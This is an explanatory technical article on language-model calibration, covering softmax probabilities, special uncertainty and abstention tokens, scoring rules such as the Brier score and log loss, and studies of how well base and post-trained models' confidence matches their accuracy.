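# Whether language models' token probabilities match their actual error rates

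## Token probabilities, special tokens and calibration

A language model predicts text by giving every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. People often read these probabilities as confidence. If a model gives "France" 84% after "Paris is the capital of", they take this as an 84% chance that the answer is right. This reading is sound only if answers given 84% are wrong about 16% of the time. A model whose probabilities match how often its answers are right is called calibrated.

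Some models also have special tokens for uncertainty. Developers train these models to emit a token meaning "I don't know", or one that requests more computing steps, where they would otherwise give a doubtful answer. The probability of a special token may or may not match the chance that the model would be wrong, depending on what the training rewarded.

### From scores to probabilities

Inside the model, the text so far becomes a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The model's last layer holds one row of weights for each token, and multiplying the hidden state by a token's row gives that token's raw score, or logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

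probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results add to 1 and form the next-token distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "Paris is the capital of" the logits are 5 for France, 3 for Germany and 2 for Italy. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, so the token probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

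The software that runs the model still has to pick one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures the distribution as a line cut into one piece per token. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the line, and it picks Germany about one time in nine. Greedy decoding always takes the largest piece, which here is France.

Users can also set a temperature T, which divides every logit before softmax. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At T = 0.5 the probability of France rises to 98%, and at T = 2 it falls to 63%. The order of the tokens stays the same, so the greedy answer is right just as often, but the probability assigned to it changes. Any claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to include the temperature.

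### Adding a token to the vocabulary

Nothing in this machinery requires a token to be a piece of text. To add a special token, developers append one row to the last layer and one to the table of input vectors, and softmax then has one more term in its sum. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, worked out what this does to the other tokens. If Z is the old sum of exponentials and z is the new token's logit, every old probability shrinks by the same factor:

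new probability = old probability × Z / (Z + exp(z))

Adding a token can severely distort a model's probabilities until the token's new embedding row is trained. Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to GPT-2, which then continued a sentence about why dogs are great with nothing but those names. GPT-2's existing logits were large and negative, while the new ones were close to 0, so after exponentiation the new names received almost all the probability. Starting the new row at the average of the existing rows prevents this by limiting the new token's probability to about 1/n in a vocabulary of n tokens. The library function *resize_token_embeddings* now does this by default.

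So a special token's probability starts out as an accident of initialisation, and any meaning it has comes from later training.

### Four kinds of special token

Researchers have given similar names to tokens that do quite different jobs.

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) appends copies of a content-free pause token to a language model's prompt and ignores the model's output until it has processed the last copy. Two pauses after "Donald lost his", for example, give the model two extra computing steps before it must produce "mind". Training skipped the loss wherever the next token was a pause, so the model never learned to predict pauses and has no trained pause probability to compare with an error rate.

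*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model get more time before answering by producing a don't-know output, for example in response to "Donald lost his". The system then feeds it a pause token and lets it try again. The model can repeat this up to a fixed limit, and at the last step it has to answer.

*I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) added an abstention token, [IDK], to the vocabulary for cases where the model would otherwise be wrong. A model about to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" should emit [IDK] instead, and the user gets no answer.

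Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained models to follow each answer with one of two tokens, "confident" or "unconfident". For example, a model might answer a medical exam question with option B, then add "unconfident". To get a graded score, the researchers divide the probability of the "confident" token by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. If "confident" has a probability of 60% and "unconfident" 20%, the score is 0.75.

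Abstention tokens and don't-know outputs reduce the answer's probability because they share the same 100%, while a confidence token has its own step and leaves the answer's probability unchanged. If [IDK] takes 40% in the toy example and the other logits stay the same, France drops from 84% to 51%, although the odds of France against Germany are unchanged. Dividing by the remaining 60% brings France back to 84%, and Galashov and colleagues rescale their answer probabilities this way. Anyone testing such a model's answers has to choose which of the two figures to use.

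### What calibration means

Let "correct" be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

E[correct | confidence = c] = c

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all its answers at confidence c, the share that is right equals c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right.

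The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints an early check from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that put its chance between 40% and 49%. That is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have shown this, because a 45% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts. For a language model, it also depends on the set of questions, so the same model can be well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on arithmetic.

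The definition above, which Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration, covers only the model's top answer. A stricter version, multiclass calibration, requires the whole distribution to match. Among all questions with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, the first option should be right 84.4% of the time, the second 11.4% and the third 4.2%. Even then, the error rate depends on how the software picks answers. Greedy answers to these questions would be wrong 16% of the time and sampled answers about 27%, since a sampled answer is right with probability 0.844² + 0.114² + 0.042² ≈ 0.73.

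The definition of calibration applies most directly to token probabilities when one token is the whole answer, as with the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is harder with open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probability of "It's" doesn't measure the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

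### Ten answers at 70%

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gives each answer 70%. The table sets out three ways this could go.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Ten answers that each have a confidence of 0.7 form a single point. If seven are right, the point lies on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. If only five are right, it lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and if nine are right, it lies above, which indicates underconfidence.

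Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the model also gave ten answers at 90% and got eight right, the gap in that bin would be 0.1. The gap in the 70% bin, where it got seven of ten right, is zero, so the ECE over all twenty answers would be 0.05. One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Ten answers are also far too few to judge calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model answering at 70% confidence would get exactly seven of ten right only 27% of the time.

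The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For ten answers each given a probability of 70%, of which seven are right, it is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, here −(7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3) / 10 = 0.61. Lower is better for both. The main difference between them is in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer given a probability of 99.99% has a Brier score of almost 1, the maximum, and a log loss of 9.2. At 100%, the log loss is infinite.

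In the top row of the table, nine of ten answers given at 70% confidence are right. That is badly calibrated, but it gets a better Brier score and log loss than the calibrated result of seven right. Both scores depend on other things besides calibration.

### Why both scores favour the true probability

Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the probability that the model states. The expected Brier score is

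q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term vanishes only at p = q. The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is again lowest at p = q.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking scores are not. One example is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability of a right answer is q, the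 expected score is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For q = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a model trained to minimize this score would learn to state 100% for answers that are right 70% of the time.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed his score because weather forecasters had been adjusting their forecasts to suit the scoring system. Under his rule, a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them.

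Log loss matters for language models in particular because it is the usual loss for next-token prediction. Each prediction's loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, but the average over many similar contexts depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that can follow. If one token follows 80% of the time and another 20%, only a forecast of 80% and 20% gives the lowest average loss. Training on text therefore pushes a model towards the true frequencies of that text. Whether real models reach those frequencies, and still match them on questions people care about, has to be measured.

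### Calibrated and useless

If a model gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. But since its confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

A second model also gets 70 of 100 questions right, but it states 90% on fifty of them, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other fifty, of which 25 are right. It too has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for the first model. The missing quantity is resolution, which is how far a model's probabilities separate the answers that prove right from those that prove wrong. The Brier score splits into three parts:

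Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Both models have an overall accuracy of 0.7, so uncertainty is 0.21 for each. The first model scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The second model's two groups have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, each 0.2 away from 0.7, so its resolution is 0.04 and it scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

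Brier's own example shows the same pattern. He scored ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. His scale runs from 0 to 2, so these scores are 0.21 and 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale used above.

Resolution does not depend on whether the stated probabilities are correct. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that a person who is completely confident and wrong on every yes-or-no judgement gets a perfect score for resolution, because someone else could reverse the judgements. Miscalibration is therefore easier to fix than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, observe that statistical correction can always restore reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution. If a model states 70% on everything and is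 right half the time, relabelling 70% as 50% fixes its calibration, but its probabilities still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A poor recalibration method can even sharply reduce resolution. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined image classifiers after histogram binning, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency found in its bin. On a set of pictures in 100 classes, one version cut average miscalibration by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. An earlier study that looked only at calibration error had ranked this version best.

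A special token's probability can also match the error rate without showing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model would get 30% of questions wrong if it had to answer them all, and it gives its abstention token a probability of 30% on every question. The token's probability matches the error rate exactly, but any threshold on it would reject either every answer or none.

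## What an "I don't know" probability could be expected to match

If a model is calibrated, the probability it gives an answer matches how often answers with that probability are right. This standard doesn't apply to an abstention token, because "I don't know" is neither a right nor a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France. Anyone testing whether the token's probability is calibrated first has to decide what it should equal.

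### Four candidate quantities

Each of four facts about a question gives a model's abstention probability a different target. Suppose a model gets a history question that it would answer wrongly 40% of the time if the abstention token were blocked. In the training text, people reply "I don't know" to 10% of questions like this one. One more computing step would cut the model's error rate from 40% to 35%. The developers' scoring rule rewards an answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

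| What the probability could stand for | Value for this question |
|---|---|
| Forced-answer error rate | 40% |
| Frequency of "I don't know" in the training text | 10% |
| Expected gain from more computing | 5 percentage points |
| Decision to abstain, since 60% is below the 75% threshold | close to 100% |

Of the quantities an "I don't know" probability could be expected to match, only the forced-answer error rate measures how often the model is wrong when it has to answer. It is also the closest to the purpose of Cohen and colleagues' [IDK] token, which is meant to replace wrong answers.

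An "I don't know" probability could reasonably be expected to match the expected gain from more computation, which can be lowest where the error rate is highest. For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday will almost always guess it wrong, but its expected gain from another computing step is close to zero.

### Abstaining as often as the training text

A base model learns to predict text, so its probability for "I don't know" should approach the frequency of that reply in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where the consequences can be worked out exactly. The facts are arbitrary, such as birthdays, and follow no pattern that a model could learn. The correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a list of possible answers. The training text contains no errors, and it gives the correct answer with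 probability α and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α.

Their calibrated model memorizes every answer it has seen. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 − α on every question, whether or not it has seen the answer. It gives the remaining α to the answer if it has seen it, and otherwise spreads α evenly over the whole list.

With α = 0.9 and 365 possible dates, the model behaves as follows.

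| | Birthday seen in training | Birthday not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of the right date | 90% | 0.25% |
| Probability of a wrong date | 0% | 89.75% |
| Forced-answer error rate | 0% | 99.7% |

For people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen, 364 of every 365 attempted answers are wrong, yet it abstains only 10% of the time. It abstains just as often for people whose birthdays it has memorized.

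The probabilities of the dates do show the difference. Dividing them by 90%, the total probability of all answers other than "I don't know", gives 100% for a memorized date and 1/365 for a guessed one, which match how often such dates are right. So this model's answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its abstention probability doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

The construction includes the correct abstention rate for every question, which a real model would have to infer from similar questions. Real text may be more helpful than the construction, because people probably say "I don't know" more often about obscure subjects, which a model will also have seen less about. But the probability would then reflect what the writers didn't know, which only partly overlaps with what the model gets wrong.

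Nor does a training text with plenty of "I don't know" replies prevent the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model trained on N examples in this setting satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong, with abstentions counted as valid. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others the training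 text missed.

### A different definition of calibration

The δ in this formula differs from the confidence calibration of the previous section. To compute it, take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then compare how often the model produces a response from this set with how often the training text contains one:

δ = |model's share in the set − training text's share in the set|

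For birthdays, the cut-off is 1/364, or 0.27%. If the model hasn't seen the birthday, each date has a probability of 0.25%, which is below the cut-off, so the set contains only "I don't know". That reply makes up 10% of the model's output and 10% of the text. If the model has seen the birthday, the set contains the right date and "I don't know", which together make up 100% of the model's output and 100% of the text. So δ is zero in both cases.

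Unlike testing confidence calibration, measuring δ doesn't require an answer key, because it compares the model's output with its training text. A low δ is also a much looser requirement, because it involves only one cut-off and the total probability above it. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, even if it had learned nothing about language. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this "a weak form" of calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work.

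Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probability of every response in the set by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s at s = 1 is the model's share in the set minus the text's share. If the shares differ, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training that can make such a change hasn't yet reached a minimum.

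An abstention token that matched the forced-answer error rate would fail this test. Suppose that half of the birthday questions concern people whose birthdays the model has seen. The token's probability would have to be 0% for them and 99.7% for everyone else. Such a model would almost never state a wrong date, but its δ would be about 0.5, because it would output "I don't know" far more often than its training text does on one half of the questions and less often on the other. The token can't match both the text and the error rate here, so making it track errors requires a training objective other than plain text prediction.

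### Abstaining as a decision

A model may also abstain because a scoring rule makes it worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when q is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the best policy is to answer when q is 76% and abstain when q is 74%. The ideal abstention probability jumps from 0 to 1 between these two cases, while the forced-answer error rate rises only from 24% to 26%. Kalai and colleagues call following this policy at every threshold "behavioral calibration." A model could follow it perfectly without its abstention probability ever equaling an error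 rate.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this decision in ten open models. They took the highest logit among the ordinary tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted it from the highest logit among all other tokens. If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

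The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was compared, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was still zero or positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. On one of these, the model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. The abstention token therefore had a probability of at most 4%, even though the question has no definite answer.

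The decision to abstain can also depend more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold stated as 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. When the prompt told the models never to abstain, their error rates ranged from 39% to 65%. Because one added line can change the abstention rate by 71 percentage points, that rate is a poor estimate of any of these error rates and is not good evidence that the models apply the threshold.

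An abstention probability can still be related to the chance of error without being equal to it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' confidence in a first phase predicted which questions they abstained on in a second. Calibrated confidence scores predicted abstention better than raw log-probabilities did.

### Abstained questions show no errors

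An abstention token's probability is hard to test against the forced-answer error rate because a model that abstains gives no answer to mark. The error rate on the questions it does answer is a poor substitute, since a model with a useful abstention token abstains on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat this as a missing-data problem. They define a model's counterfactual score as its expected score if it had not been allowed to abstain. In one of their simulations, two classifiers were right on 86% and 81% of the cases they answered. Without abstention, they would have been right on 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 5.

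An outsider who can't switch abstention off can sometimes estimate the score the model would get without it. If the model abstains at random with some probability, it will sometimes answer similar questions, and the outsider can give the rarer answers more weight. For example, an answer to a question that the model answers only one time in five counts five times. This requires every question to have some chance of an answer. If a model always abstains on certain questions, its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad without changing the data. Greedy decoding creates this situation because it always selects the abstention token when that token has the highest probability.

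A tester with access to the model can block the token by setting its logit to minus infinity. The model then has to give an answer, which the tester can mark.

The other option is to use the original model's answers, from before it learned to abstain. The two methods can give different error rates, because training a new token changes weights that also affect the answers. If the original model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the trained model gets 350 wrong with its token blocked, an average abstention probability of 30% would match the original model's error rate but be five percentage points below the forced-answer error rate. The original model's errors are the right comparison for testing whether the token learned to predict that model's mistakes, while the forced-answer error rate is better for estimating how often users would get wrong answers today if the model couldn't abstain.

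Changing the prompt is a third way to get an answer, and it can also change the answer. Moon compared the models' own abstentions with an equal number chosen by a score for how likely the model judged its answer to be right. The models' own abstentions discarded 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the score-based ones. With two other ways of handling answers that differed between prompts, the difference was 1.3 and 14.8.

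Forced answers have shown very different error rates on abstained questions:

- In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered questions from documents it had retrieved. It was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer. On those where it had abstained, its forced answers were right only 11% of the time.
- One of Moon's models, OLMo 3 7B, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right.
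- *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Models that had chosen "Unknown" were right about 66% of the time once that option was gone.

On questions where models abstained, their forced answers were wrong 89% of the time in one experiment and 34% in another. The tasks and the ways of forcing an answer differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they show that abstaining doesn't imply a fixed error rate.

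### Calibration among the remaining answers

Abstention can also disturb the calibration of the answers a model still gives. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 60% confidence and 600 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If an abstention token then removes 300 wrong answers and 100 right ones, 500 of the remaining 600 answers are right, or about 83%.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
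|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Removed by the token | 100 | 300 | 25% | 60% |
| Remaining | 500 | 100 | 83% | 60% |

The remaining answers are underconfident by 23 percentage points, even though the token correctly flagged wrong answers that the confidence score didn't separate from right ones. The more information of this kind a token adds, the further the old confidence scores will be from the accuracy of the remaining answers.

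Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call calibration among answered questions selective calibration. In the notation of the previous section, it requires that for every confidence level c that still occurs,

E[correct | confidence = c, answered] = c

A calibrated model stays calibrated if it chooses which questions to answer by confidence score alone. All answers at the same confidence then have the same chance of removal, so the ones that remain are as accurate as before. If the model above dropped 400 of its 1,000 answers at random, it would lose about 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones. About 360 of the remaining 600 would be right, still 60%.

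The same holds for a fixed cut-off. If the model also gave 1,000 answers at 90%, of which 900 were right, a cut-off of 75% would remove every answer at 60% and keep every answer at 90%. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that a calibrated yes-or-no classifier that answers only above a confidence cut-off has an accuracy at least as high as the cut-off.

Abstention can also make a miscalibrated model look calibrated. If only 500 of the 1,000 answers at 60% were right, the model would be overconfident. If an "I don't know" token then removed 200 wrong answers and 50 right ones, 450 of the remaining 750 would be right, which is 60%. Fisch and colleagues use this effect deliberately by training a separate selector to reject cases where the confidence score is unreliable. In their tests on image classification and lung cancer risk, this reduced calibration error among the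 accepted cases. The underlying model did not change, so its scores on the rejected cases were no better than before.

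## Whether ordinary answer tokens are calibrated

To judge what a special token adds, a tester first needs to know how well calibrated a model's answers are without it. When base models answer directly, their confidence and accuracy usually agree to within a few percentage points. This agreement often breaks down when a model reasons before answering, writes long texts, or has been trained with reinforcement learning.

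### One token or many

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest case because the whole answer is one token. The main complication is that a vocabulary may contain both "2" and "2" with a space in front, whose probabilities should be added together. Early evidence of calibration came from such tests. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as finding that base models' next-token probabilities are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often harms this calibration.

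Longer answers split their probability among wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives these probabilities to four replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% |
| "It's Paris" | 30% |
| "Lyon" | 20% |
| "It's Lyon" | 10% |

A model can give Paris a total probability of 70% across several wordings, none of which has more than 40%. The probability of a single wording therefore understates the model's confidence in the answer, and this problem grows with length. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 12% as a whole, which is a poor measure of whether the sentence is true. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings would solve the problem, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*),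 so nobody can list them all.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the total by sampling. They draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and call the share of the largest group the model's semantic confidence. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if it gets about 70% of the questions with 70% confidence right, and its accuracy also matches its confidence at every other level.

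For short maths answers and worked solutions, a program extracts the final result and compares the strings. For other answers, a second language model extracts the core answer, and on factual questions it also judges whether two answers agree. Mistakes by this second model would distort the measured confidence. Sampling also adds some noise. With 50 draws, the estimate of a true 70% share has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

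Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that depends on four premises.

### Premise: log loss is proper

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true ones. Take all the questions on which a model has 70% semantic confidence, and suppose it gets only 60% of them right. Now multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by a factor eᵗ, and rescale so that all probabilities still add to 1. The slope of the average log loss at t = 0 is

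confidence − accuracy = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

The slope is positive, so making t slightly negative lowers the loss. The best factor is 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its log loss on them, even with a separate factor for each confidence level. They call the second condition local loss optimality.

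A proper score guarantees true probabilities only at the lowest possible loss, which no real model reaches, but local loss optimality requires much less. A model that knows few capitals can have a high log loss and still be unable to reduce it by raising or lowering its confidence in all its answers.

### Premise: training finds the easy improvements

A base model would be locally loss-optimal if pretraining found every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining does this, but they don't prove it. They cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues as partial support. Roughly, the theorem is that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments.

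Training on log loss does not always produce calibrated probabilities. Image classifiers also train on it and are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers care most about accuracy, so they often continue training after the log loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models monitor the log loss itself and stop before it rises.

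Correcting miscalibration also lowers the training loss only slightly. In the example above, correcting a gap of ten percentage points lowers the loss by only 0.023 per question. The reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so correcting a gap of one point would lower the loss by about 0.0002. Training could plausibly leave such small gaps uncorrected.

### Premise: the model can predict its own answer

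A language model can only change its confidence in an answer by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. In the example of France, the first token is "Paris" with 40%, "It's" with 40% or "Lyon" with 20%. To lower the total for Paris from 70% to 60%, the model has to multiply each first token's probability by

1 + (eᵗ − 1) × g

and rescale. Here eᵗ is 0.64, as before, and g is the chance that the answer will turn out to be Paris after that token. It is 1 for "Paris", 0.75 for "It's" and 0 for "Lyon". The new probabilities are 34%, 39% and 27%.

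Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit with access to g can do this calculation. The model therefore has to predict which answer it will give before writing it, but it doesn't have to predict whether that answer is right.

This premise is doubtful for chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A model that needs ten steps to solve a maths problem usually can't predict the result at the first step. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons this way.

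Nakkiran and colleagues tested the premise on five Qwen2.5 base models with grade-school maths problems. For each model, they trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter to produce the model's usual final answers directly from the question. The model was well calibrated where the adapter reproduced its answers closely. Calibration was poor where the adapter did worst, which was on chain-of-thought answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This supports the premise, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset. Chain-of-thought answers also differ from direct ones in other ways that could affect calibration.

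### Premise: test questions resemble the training text

The argument implies calibration only on the training text as a whole, not on each kind of question in it. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that the training text is broad enough to include material like each of their test sets, and that a model that can tell the sets apart can learn a separate adjustment for each.

They expect the premise to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most of the training text repeats a myth, log loss rewards a model for giving the myth a high probability. All their tests also put five example questions with answers before the real question, and the results might differ without those examples.

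### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition maths
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models

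The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, on the two maths sets, after chain-of-thought reasoning. The researchers measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

Nearly all base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. A base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one if it has lower confidence in its answers. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that calibration can improve with size.

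The table shows the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on competition maths. "Instruct" refers to the post-trained version.

| Version and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruct, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
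| Instruct, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of about 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost completely confident and almost always wrong. These errors may be unrepresentative, because Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a short phrase, and the researchers discarded answers that were too long. Mistral Large, another post-trained model, had errors between 0.185 and 0.310 on the same questions.

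Chain-of-thought reasoning made the base models underconfident on maths. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but often had only a small lead. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time across such questions. A user who samples one solution would be right about 60% of the time, so the confidence is too low only as an estimate of how often the most common answer is right.

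Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and mostly overconfident on competition maths. Raising or lowering their confidence on both would therefore improve calibration on one and worsen it on the other.

### Errors that build up over long text

During training, a language model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output. One odd token makes the next input less like the training text, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

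Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this effect without marking any answers as right or wrong. They compared two averages of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a text. The average over text that the model generates is its entropy, and the average over text that people wrote is its log loss. A model is entropy calibrated if

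entropy of generated text = log loss on human text

A model's text tends to become incoherent when its entropy is too high, meaning it spreads probability too widely, and repetitive when its entropy is too low.

Braverman and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on how far a small error can grow. Let ε be the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, which measures how much the two differ. At step t, the entropy can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). For ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.03 at the first token and 1.0 at the thousandth.

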